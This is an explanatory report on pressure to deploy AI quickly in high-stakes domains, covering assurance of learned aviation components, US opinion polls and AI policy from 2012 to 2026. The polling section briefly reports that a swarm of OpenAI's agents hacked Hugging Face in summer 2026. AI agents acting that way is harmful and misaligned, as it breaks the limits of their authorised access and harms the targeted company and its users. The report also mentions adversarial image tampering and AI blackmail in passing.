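# Pressure to deploy AI quickly in high-stakes domains, and the safety research that is meant to come first

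## What should be known before a learning system is trusted where mistakes do serious harm?

A learning system is software whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Companies and governments are putting these systems into vehicles, hospitals, weapons and public services, and many want to go faster. The research needed to show that the systems are safe in those settings is slower than deployment, and parts of it have no settled method yet. It is easiest to understand this research by looking at a single machine.

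In July 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), which describes a hypothetical system for keeping an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown, for example when the pilots have lost consciousness. Cameras on the nose and both wings photograph the runway. Each camera has a neural network (layers of simple numerical units whose settings come from training) that estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle of its nose to that line. A flight computer combines the results from the three cameras, and the autopilot steers. A failure could be catastrophic, so the engineers assumed the strictest assurance level in civil aviation, level A. Similar technology has already been tested in flight. AVweb (2022) reported on a joint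 project between the FAA and the company Daedalean, in which a neural-network landing system identified both runways it had trained on and runways it had not.

The runway networks learned from pictures that researchers had taken in a flight simulator and sorted by light. Paul and colleagues list how large the errors were when a network trained in one kind of light had to work in another (squared error, so lower is better):

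| Trained on | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

An engineer who tested the morning network only during the day would have thought it excellent. Training on all four conditions helps a lot, but the error at night is still four to six times the daytime error.

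A high-stakes domain is a use in which errors can kill, injure, or take away liberty or livelihood. Examples include landing aircraft, driving, medicine, weapons, policing and welfare. Prerequisite safety research is the work that has to come before deployment in such a domain to find out how a system fails, how often, and whether anything catches the failure in time. For the runway network, this includes finding out how it performs at night before its first night landing.

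### How engineers vouch for an ordinary machine

Safety engineers treat safety as a matter of degree. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and tolerable risk as the level society accepts for a given use. A machine is safe when its risk is below that level. A military flight may carry more risk than a commercial one, and the Wright brothers accepted far more than any airline passenger would.

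To reduce risk to an acceptable level, engineers write down what each part of a machine has to do. They work out how each part can fail, how likely that is and who would get hurt, and they add safeguards where the risk is too high. Every safeguard becomes a requirement, and the finished design must be traceable to the requirements so that engineers can trace an error to its cause. A team separate from the designers then tests the machine. This work produces an assurance case, or safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that the machine is acceptably safe for a stated use. The method has a good record. The National Academies note that at the 2022 fatality rate for commercial jets, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident.

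The difficulties with a learned component start with its written specification. Engineers train a network to recognize runways because nobody can write a rule for what a runway looks like. The training pictures serve as the specification instead (179,327 of them for the runway network trained on all conditions), and the National Academies point out that such a specification is always incomplete, since nobody can collect every possible input. For pictures that fall between the training examples, engineers have to assume that the network will give similar answers to similar pictures.

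Hazard analysis needs a list of the ways a component can fail, such as a valve sticking open or shut. A network's failures depend on what it has learned from its data, which can be very odd. The National Academies cite a classifier for telling bears from dogs that identified bears by the snow in the background. Paul and colleagues listed two kinds of failure for their network, one for distorted pictures unlike those in the training data and one for inputs that change over time, for example after a sensor update. They add that their list is not exhaustive. Their safeguard is a filter that rejects unfamiliar pictures before the network can misread them. But the network then gives no answer, and Paul and colleagues rate the loss of all three channels during landing as catastrophic too.

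It is also hard to trace a large network's errors to their cause. In ordinary software, a programmer can follow a wrong output to a line of code and the requirement behind it, but engineers cannot find the gaps in a network's training by reading its millions or billions of numbers.

Test results still count as evidence, but only within a system's operational domain, the range of conditions for which developers trained and tested it. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use. It can come from gaps in the training data, such as the missing night pictures, or from simulation, because simulated runways differ from real ones (every picture in the table above came from a simulator). It also appears when the mix of cases changes. Learning methods achieve a low average error by doing worse on rare cases, so a medical imaging system that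 learned at a university hospital can do badly at a hospital that mainly serves veterans or rural patients, where those cases are common.

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) of NASA's Ames Research Center calculates how many test pictures are enough for a network that spots no-entry signs while an aircraft taxies. He uses a standard statistical bound, n ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2ε², where n is the number of pictures, ε is the tolerated gap between measured and true error, and δ is the chance of a larger gap. Keeping the gap within 1.2 percentage points, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, takes 26,393 pictures. The pictures must be independent and come from the mix of conditions the aircraft will really meet, so an engineer can infer nothing about performance at night from daytime pictures, however many there are.

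The European Union Aviation Safety Agency wants developers to define the operational domain of the learned component itself and use that definition to select their data. But according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), there are no regulatory guidelines yet on the tools and methods for doing so.

All of these weaknesses carry over to the assurance case. Engineers can still write one, as Paul and colleagues were trying to do, but some of its claims will rest on assumptions about the data rather than on evidence.

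### What the National Academies want from research

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, private institutions that advise the United States on science, released the report on October 22, 2025. The foundation Open Philanthropy funded it. George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania chaired the committee, whose other members came mostly from universities, with one each from IBM and Microsoft. The report covers physical systems such as automated vehicles, medical robots and the power grid, and describes what was known at the end of 2024. It does not cover chatbots, computer security or most of the human side of safety.

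People worry about deliberate misuse of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and about loss of human control over them, as well as physical harm. The National Academies treat physical safety as one part of AI safety. The questions in this section also apply to a frontier model once someone uses it to steer a machine or advise a doctor.

The committee says its most important finding is that machine learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and hardly talk to each other. Thomas Dietterich, a committee member, told Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, that his own field, machine learning, has looked mainly at average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. This focus on averages leads to the committee's technical finding that current learned components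 fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical methods discount rare events. The committee also finds that the benefits are real, that the work needs a new engineering discipline drawing on both fields, and that standards and test methods are still missing. These findings are the judgements of experts who reviewed existing work, and they are more useful for identifying what nobody can yet do than for measuring how dangerous any particular system is.

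Four properties head the list of what the National Academies want from research.

Uncertainty quantification means that a component gives a reliable measure of its uncertainty about each input. One technique, conformal prediction, returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, say 99%. The set is larger for harder pictures. A car whose camera system returns a large set can slow down and take more pictures. But the 99% has to hold for the pictures the car takes in use, so distribution shift undermines this technique too.

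Traceability would let an engineer trace an error to the training data behind it, or to the moment the system left its operational domain. For the classifier of bears and dogs, a map of the image regions that determined its answer would have highlighted the snow. Such maps exist, but reviewing them takes a lot of labour, and the National Academies ask for methods that scale.

Competence modelling is the ability to detect an input that lies outside what the component has learned. The committee's example is a diagnostic system that should detect when an X-ray shows a disease it has never trained on. This is hard because a classifier learns only the features it needs to tell its known classes apart. If the new disease differs from known ones only in other features, the network represents it as it would a known disease and fails to flag it.

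Robustness means staying accurate under a known range of disturbances, such as fog or heavy snow obscuring a stop sign. It also covers deliberate tampering. Tiny changes to a photograph of a school bus made one well-known network label it an ostrich. On RobustBench, a benchmark for attacks of this kind, researchers had not raised accuracy much above 70%. Mathematical proof of robustness would be better than testing, but the National Academies judged verification methods to be orders of magnitude behind the image models in use. The runway network's creators shrank each picture to 8 by 16 pixels to keep the network simple enough for a verification program to check.

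### Ninety-seven per cent and one in a billion

According to the National Academies report, the best image classifier gets 3% of pictures wrong on ImageNet, a standard benchmark, while a common baseline for a safety-critical system is an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The National Academies conclude that existing machine learning methods alone cannot close this gap.

The conclusion holds up, but the comparison doesn't measure how large the gap is, because the two figures have different units. The 97%, from a 2019 paper, is a share of still photographs. One in a billion is a limit on how often a whole system fails, which safety engineers normally state per hour of operation or per flight. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 in an hour. Most wrong labels will hurt nobody, but a run of fifty in a row might kill someone. To convert one figure into the other, an engineer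 needs to know which errors matter, how many the rest of the machine can tolerate, and whether they come in clusters.

Pai explains that developers of conventional aviation software never had to show a failure probability. Regulators apply numerical limits to hardware, but for software they prescribe how rigorously developers must work, on the theory that rigour finds the mistakes. Learned components may well face a numerical test that the software they replace did not.

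Pai's sign detector shows how the conversion works. The pilot remains the main safeguard against taxiing into a closed area and the detector only adds a warning, so the target is mild: it may miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The detector gets 12 pictures as the aircraft approaches, and raises the alarm if it finds the sign in at least 6. It fails, then, when it misses the sign in 7 or more. If it misses 10% of single pictures, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance of that is

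P(failure) = Σ (12 choose i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(12−i), for i from 7 to 12, ≈ 0.00005,

or 5 in 100,000. The target is met with room to spare by a network that is wrong on every tenth picture. Anyone who thinks 97% accuracy rules a component out should look at this example.

By the same arithmetic, six fully independent components, each wrong 3% of the time, would seem to meet even the one-in-a-billion target, provided that one correct component is enough. The probability that all six are wrong together is 0.03⁶, or about 0.7 in a billion, compared with 24 in a billion for five components. But one correct component is enough only if the machine can identify which one is correct. If it has to go by majority on a yes-or-no question, it will give the wrong answer when four or more components are wrong, which has a probability of about 12 in a million.

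The larger problem is the assumption that errors are independent. Six networks with the same kind of camera and similar training data will tend to be wrong about the same pictures. Suppose that on one occasion in 10,000 the light is so bad that all six fail. The joint failure rate is then at least one in 10,000, more than 100,000 times the rate calculated by multiplication. The runway table shows this effect: the morning, afternoon and overcast networks had separate training data and agree well enough by day, but all of them go badly wrong at night. Three cameras on one aircraft would be in the same darkness. Pai's 12 pictures are taken a few seconds apart at most, so they share fog and glare too. If they all succeeded or failed together, the detector would miss 10% of signs, 500 times its target.

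Redundancy improves safety to the extent that the duplicates fail for different reasons. This is the reason to add radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to a camera instead of a second camera, and the National Academies suggest both radar and lidar. Engineers have to measure how much a given pair of sensors improves safety in the conditions where each sensor performs worst.

### What can wait until the system is in use

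Developers can learn much of what matters before the system carries any passengers. They can state the operational domain, divide it into scenarios and measure the error in each, including the rare and dangerous ones. A separate team can collect its own test data and change image backgrounds to see whether the network has learned a shortcut. Engineers can check that the component's confidence scores match how often it is right. They can also build the fallback and test that it works when the component stops producing output. These methods are ordinary, and one of them revealed the night-time failure of the runway networks.

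Other evidence comes only from use. Developers can hold back some unfamiliar objects from training and test whether the system detects them, but the National Academies say nobody can check before deployment whether those objects resemble the surprises of the next ten years. Researchers also can't fully establish in a laboratory how attentive a pilot stays when working with a machine that is almost always right. The rates of very rare failures are also learned only from use, and the number of test miles needed to establish them is a separate problem.

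No learning system in an open environment could therefore meet a demand for complete proof before any use. The committee instead proposes what it calls an outer loop, a cycle of detecting what is new, collecting data on it, retraining, and validating again. It also wants an independent body to analyse accidents and near misses. These measures are a reason to allow limited use with a working fallback and close monitoring, but not to skip tests that developers could have run beforehand. The committee writes that it "does not advocate for the public to broadly trust" safety-critical systems with learned components. The loop also needs research, because the National Academies found little in the academic literature, the standards or engineering practice on how to evaluate learned components once they are in service.

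## Who wants faster deployment, and does the public agree?

Deployment pressure is anything that rewards putting a system into use earlier, such as an order, a deadline, money or public demand. A government that hurries deployment because voters ask it to has a better excuse than one that hurries over their objections. Pollsters asked Americans about the pace of AI many times in 2025 and 2026, and very few respondents wanted it to go faster.

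### Where the pressure comes from

President Donald Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", have also argued that the US could lose its lead because of regulation, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026). The argument has some force for weapons, because American delay won't keep a weapon off the battlefield if a rival is going to field it anyway. It has much less force for hospital software, since a Chinese hospital that adopts a diagnostic system first doesn't harm American patients.

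The government is also a customer. The news agency AP reported that in June 2026 Trump told the military and the national security agencies to speed up their use of AI, in a memo that also required an updated directive on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense) was already in a dispute with Anthropic, an AI company that wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the company had to allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Trump tried to stop federal agencies from using Anthropic's chatbot, Hegseth sought to label the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

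Another argument for faster deployment is economic growth. Trump has made AI a central part of his economic agenda, as a source of investment and jobs, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Few voters seem to believe that AI will create jobs. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) lists more specific benefits that skeptics of regulation cite: faster drug discovery, wider access to legal and medical expertise, and small businesses that can operate like large ones.

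AI companies have a commercial interest in selling sooner, but they disagree about pace. In late September 2026, executives from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised outside safety assessments and stricter internal controls, and the government made no new federal rules. The absence of new rules suits companies that dislike regulation, but it doesn't prove that lobbying produced the result, because Trump already favoured a hands-off approach. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised to slow development of the most advanced models and called for stricter safeguards.

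Some people would benefit directly from earlier use. A blind person has more to gain from a safe driverless taxi than most passengers, and software that reads scans is more useful in a town without a radiologist than in a teaching hospital. Road-safety campaigners can argue that human drivers kill people during every year of testing. A war or an epidemic can create similar urgency for a whole country, since the alternative to an unproven system may be nothing. These are the most sympathetic reasons for speed, but national polls barely reflect them, because a group that makes up 1% of the population contributes about ten people to a sample of 1,000.

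### How many Americans want AI to go faster

Pew Research Center asked adults whether AI was advancing "too quickly", "too slowly" or "at about the right pace" (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a similar question from AP-NORC, the polling centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC.

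Other pollsters included a drawback of caution in their questions. Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) describes a choice between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

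In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 30% of respondents chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down for the same purpose. The Egyptian news site El Balad, in *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, reports that 14% chose to keep the current pace and 5% chose to speed up.

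| Poll | Who answered | For caution | For speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | 63% "too quickly" | 2% "too slowly" |
| Labow, for AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | 64% too quickly | 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 1,202 US adults | 77% stop or slow down | 5% speed up |
| Vigers and Lall, for Gallup | US adults | 80% keep the rules | 9% as quickly as possible |
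| Balara, for Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | about 80% careful | about 20% rapid |

Support for moving quickly on AI is below 10% in polls that don't mention China, and roughly twice as high in a Fox News poll that does. Some of the difference may be because the Fox question had no middle option.

This caution predates the security breaches of summer 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pew polled five months before the hack and AP-NORC two months after it, and their results were almost the same. Pew Research Center (2026) also shows little recent change in the longer trend. In the months after ChatGPT came out, the share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. It was 52% again in June 2026.

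Americans do care about the race with China. In Gallup's survey, 79% thought it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a poll of 2,051 adults, reports that the public wants AI development to slow down but also to be faster than China's. Both are possible only if China slows down too, or if the US has a large enough lead.

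Most people choose safety over speed when pollsters make them pick one. They did so in Fox's poll and in Change Research's February 2026 poll of 1,741 registered voters, where choosing safety could mean losing the lead. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important priority for the government, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China.

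AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared 5,410 US adults with 1,013 authors and presenters from AI conferences, all surveyed in 2024. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years, against 17% of the public. The gap was similar for personal benefit (76% against 24%). The experts have a professional stake in the field, and their figures describe only those who chose to answer. Despite their optimism, the experts, like the public, worried more that government regulation would be too lax than that it would go too far. Six in ten university experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly.

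All of these people live in the United States, so none of this shows what people want in countries that may be more enthusiastic.

### Would people want a hospital to wait?

Most of these questions are about AI in general. Someone can think chatbots are improving too quickly and still want her hospital to buy better software for reading scans. The answer "too fast" may also partly express surprise. In March 2026, 51% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

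People are warmer towards some high-stakes uses. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025), 53% said yes to AI that helps police identify suspects, for example by facial recognition, and 42% said no. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at the university, said most people also saw promise in medical innovation. Gallup found that Americans still rate AI as worse than people at driving and giving medical advice, but since 2023 the share who think so has fallen by seven points for driving and five for medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds now think AI does the job about as well as a person. Acceptance has therefore grown slightly in two of the domains where mistakes do the most harm, even though opinion of AI as a whole has worsened.

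Even so, polls suggest that most people want AI systems tested before release. The closest question on this comes from Demand Progress (2025), a campaign group, which asked 2,000 adults whether companies should have "to prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public". Of these, 76% said yes, 12% said no, and the rest were unsure. The question listed just before it was whether AI could blackmail users or help people make biological or nuclear weapons, which probably made some respondents more cautious. But Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 72% told Gallup that independent experts should test systems before release.

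The National Academies want much the same order. Their committee asks regulators to stop relying on investigations after accidents and to have manufacturers demonstrate sufficient safety before a system goes into broad use. Some of the evidence comes only from use, so much depends on what counts as "sufficient" and "broad". People can easily agree to "even if it slows development" over the phone, but pollsters haven't asked them how much evidence would be enough, or how many deaths from delay they would accept while researchers collect it.

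### How the wording changes the numbers

In a June 2026 experiment, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters about banning data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, from their area. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to follow safety and security rules, 38% chose it. The ban was worded identically both times, so whether a majority supported it depended on the alternative offered.

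The institute also asked about federal oversight in eight ways. Support ranged from 59%, for having the government run national-security tests on the strongest models, to 78%, when voters had to choose between mandatory standards and no regulation. It is reassuring that a majority favored oversight every time, but a single percentage from one such poll means little.

Offering a middle option also makes a large difference to poll results. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, 53% said more harm and 34% said more good. Gallup asked about society and let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. More than half chose that answer, while 39% said more harm and 9% said more good.

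Polls disagree even on how concern varies with age. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, concern rose from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those 65 and over. But younger adults were more negative on a similar subject in an October 2026 ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, where 65% of those under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those 40 and over, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Sampling may explain part of the difference, since the AI Policy Institute recruited from online panels that people join by choice, while Ipsos used a probability-based sample.

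It also matters who pays for a poll, because advocacy groups commission polls to help them lobby. Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against the uncontrolled development of advanced AI, reported that nearly three-quarters of adults support slow, heavily regulated development. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) collects similar results in a memo. These polls would deserve more suspicion if the other polls had produced different results, but the Gallup survey that found 80% support for keeping safety rules was done with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank whose main cause is American competitiveness.

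### Using AI while wanting rules for it

Americans are using AI more often. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of adults who use it every day in their personal lives rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% in November, and the share who never do fell from 51% to 38%. Daily use at work rose from 15% to 23%. A company could reasonably take these figures as demand, and may trust them more than opinion polls.

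Nearly seven in ten of the 1,000 likely voters in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) wanted the government to do more to regulate AI instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves. Julie Durham, a 60-year-old Republican in Georgia who used ChatGPT to help plan a trip abroad, told the newspaper that both government and companies should be accountable for AI, because she worries about where her personal information goes.

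This is consistent, just as people who drive every day can also want speed limits, and giving up the car wouldn't protect them from other drivers. In the ABC poll, half of adults said AI was good for them personally, although 57% called it bad for society. AI users do seem somewhat more trusting. Gallup found that 46% of them trust AI to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 31% of all adults, though that could be because people who trust AI are more willing to try it.

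Somebody's use of a chatbot to plan a holiday is also weak evidence of whether they would accept a learning system in an ambulance. A chatbot user can check a hotel suggestion and ignore it, while a pedestrian has no way to check or ignore an automated car's decisions.

### Whom politicians listen to

On AI regulation, federal policy is much closer to the arguments about China and growth than to public opinion. The ABC poll found that two-thirds of Americans, including 54% of Republicans, think the federal government does too little to regulate AI. The administration responded to the summer's incidents with a voluntary accord. Federal proposals to stop states from regulating AI keep returning, but only 16% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey support a complete bar.

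Data centres are the exception. Quinnipiac found that opposition to one in the respondent's own community rose from 65% in March 2026 to 72% in September, and many candidates from both parties are now running against AI expansion. The Georgia voters who opposed new centres cited the environment, local quality of life, and water and electricity use. Politicians seem to respond when AI infrastructure is built near voters and their power bills rise, but voters see no similar charge when a diagnostic system is inadequately tested.

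Voters would also struggle to turn their caution into policy. In the ABC poll, 49% trusted neither party to handle AI. When asked who should oversee it, Fox's respondents split almost evenly between the tech industry, state governments and Congress. Matt Levendusky of the Annenberg Public Policy Center thinks either party could win support with a convincing approach, since concern is bipartisan, but neither has done so yet.

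One administration and one election season can't show whether legislators act because they fear China, believe in growth or were asked to by companies. To find out, researchers would have to compare votes on many bills with opinion in each district and with lobbying records. The polls do show that the general public isn't the main source of the pressure. When YouGov (2026) asked in late spring whether AI was moving too slowly, 1% said yes. The public does contribute as customers and by wanting to stay ahead of China. But most of the pressure in the US comes from a government worried about a rival and from the money to be made, with real but narrower demand from people who would benefit directly.

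## How has government policy moved towards faster deployment since the early 2010s?

Governments that want new technology in use sooner have set deadlines and adoption targets, granted waivers (official permission to skip a requirement that would otherwise apply), postponed legal duties, and changed what their safety institutes work on. Most of them have also paid for some safety research along the way. These are the main steps since 2012:

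| Date | Step | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | US aviation act | Deadline for admitting drones, with exemptions |
| 2016 | US research plan | Research priorities |
| 2017 | Chinese AI plan | Targets for the size of the industry |
| 2019–2020 | US order and budget-office guidance | Instructions to regulators, waivers |
| 2021 | US security commission | Recommended target date |
| 2023 | US order and Bletchley summit | Duty to report safety tests, voluntary testing |
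| 2025 | US orders and action plan, renamed institutes | End of the reporting duty, narrower safety mandates |
| 2025 | China's "AI Plus" | Adoption targets |
| 2026 | EU amendment | Delay of duties |
| 2026 | US order and accord | Voluntary access and audits |

### From drones to a race with China

In February 2012 the US Congress gave the FAA until 30 September 2015 to integrate civilian drones safely into the national airspace. Most drones at the time followed a person's radio commands or a programmed route, and were not learning systems. But the act is a good early example of legislators setting a deadline before engineers had worked out how a drone would detect and avoid other aircraft.

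In 2014 the Department of Transportation's inspector general warned that the Federal Aviation Administration would miss its deadline, partly because government and industry had not agreed on standards for avoiding collisions. The agency did miss it, and its first general rule for small commercial drones took effect in August 2016. The rule required operators to fly by day and keep the drone in sight, so that a person could watch for collisions, which engineers could not yet automate. In the meantime the agency had granted thousands of exemptions to film crews, surveyors and other businesses, and researchers had six test ranges that Congress had ordered. The deadline probably sped things up and did little obvious harm, because the agency could miss it and then allow only the uses that avoided the unsolved problem.

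The Obama administration's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) listed seven priorities for federal research and set no deadline for deploying AI. One priority was the safety and security of AI systems, on the grounds that people need assurance about a system before it is widely used. The National Academies asked for something similar nine years later. However, the 2016 plan left funding decisions to individual agencies, so it endorsed safety research but did not guarantee that anyone would do it.

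In July 2017, China's State Council planned for the core AI industry to be worth more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and a trillion by 2030, when China was to be the world's main centre of AI innovation. The State Council also wanted laws, ethical norms and an ability to assess the safety of AI in place by 2025, but it gave no figures for these. It is much harder for officials to show that a country has become able to assess safety than to show that an industry has reached 400 billion yuan.

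President Trump's first executive order on AI, in February 2019, directed US agencies to prioritise AI research and reduce barriers to using the technology. In November 2020 the White House budget office issued guidance telling regulators to avoid a precautionary approach with standards so high that society lost the benefits of AI, and to consider waivers and pilot programmes. The guidance also listed safety among its principles and told regulators to compare an AI system with whatever it would replace. That comparison is fair for a driverless car, since human drivers also make mistakes, but it requires measuring how often each fails. The 2019 order helped a little with this by also directing the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to develop a plan for technical standards.

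The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, delivered its final report in March 2021 and put rivalry with China at the centre of its case. The commissioners wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, and federal spending on non-military AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. They also gave a chapter to "justified confidence" in AI systems and asked for more investment in test and evaluation, which means systematically checking a system against its requirements. They saw no conflict between moving quickly and establishing confidence, since a commander will not use a system that nobody trusts, but in practice a target date is easier to enforce than a requirement for justified confidence.

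Leaders of the G7, the group of large rich democracies, took a similar approach. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, reviews their statements from 2016 onwards and finds mostly enthusiasm for AI, with safety as one item in a list. In 2018, for example, the leaders promised to encourage industry to address "accountability, assurance, liability, security, safety" and bias, but they set no specific requirements to meet before releasing a system.

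### The cautious turn of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Within months, a well-known open letter called for a pause in training more powerful models, OpenAI's chief executive warned Congress about human extinction, and politicians responded quickly.

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its opening lines describe AI as having "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". Biden used a law on defence production to make developers report to the government on their largest models, defined as those that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and to include the results of safety tests. Even this order wasn't purely cautious, because Biden also called for more responsible deployment of AI in the federal government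 and in consumer industries, according to the policy database AGORA's summary, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

Two days later the British government opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Several companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. Britain had already put £100 million into a task force that became its AI Safety Institute, and the US announced its own institute the same month. The institutes were the most useful result of 2023 for safety research, because governments now employed people who could test frontier models themselves.

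But the testers could only work on what companies gave them. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported in 2024 that the British institute could not get access to some developers' models for the tests that were supposed to be its main work. The committee wanted the next government to name the companies that had refused.

Opposition to the cautious turn began almost at once, well before Trump returned to office. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding EU rules for general-purpose models and proposed that companies regulate themselves. France had itself suggested such rules only 18 months earlier. Kraus connects the change to Mistral, a French AI company founded in the meantime. Cédric O, a former minister and one of Mistral's co-founders, warned that the EU's AI Act could kill the company. In Britain, a House of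 Lords committee concluded in 2024 that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and that the country could miss an "AI goldrush", according to ITPro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'*. The peers wanted more attention to realistic near-term risks rather than less safety work, but their criticism was also useful to people who wanted less.

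### The reversal of 2025

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and the next president can withdraw it. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan within 180 days, according to the reprint on CustomsMobile. Developers had been required to report their safety tests for less than 15 months. The Commerce Department had proposed detailed rules for the reports in September 2024 but never finished them.

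In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that restrictions would mean "paralyzing" an unusually promising technology, and criticised "hand-wringing about safety", as Kraus recounts. The US and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing statement.

Days later the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, although it had promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. In June the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and was also asked to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. Both institutes kept testing models for security threats, and a government laboratory may well do better work on fewer subjects. But bias is a safety problem in some of the domains where learning systems do the most damage. For example, if police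 software misidentifies black men more often than others, more of them can be wrongly detained.

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, included a section on removing "red tape and onerous regulation". It recommended taking misinformation, diversity and climate change out of the Risk Management Framework, NIST's voluntary guide for organisations that use AI. The plan also supported research on robustness and interpretability (working out why a model gives the answers it does), and it recommended more testing. The administration opposed requiring companies to do safety work before release, but it was much less opposed to the government funding some of that work.

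Kraus gives several reasons for the change besides Trump. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model in January that frightened American investors, and European politicians worried about falling behind. Companies could point to large revenues and satisfied users. Some Republicans believed that "AI safety" was another name for left-wing social policy. Allies who wanted to stay on good terms with Trump had a reason not to argue. At its summit that year, NATO published a plan to adopt new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need and to accept some "acquisition and procedural risks".

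In August China's State Council set targets under the name "AI Plus" for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, across fields that include industry, health care and public administration. These targets measure how widely systems are used, not how well they work, so an official who has to reach 70% has little reason to look hard for failures. China does have a binding check before release, which the US lacked at the time. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. But much of that assessment is about forbidden content, so passing it doesn't show that a model can read X-rays accurately.

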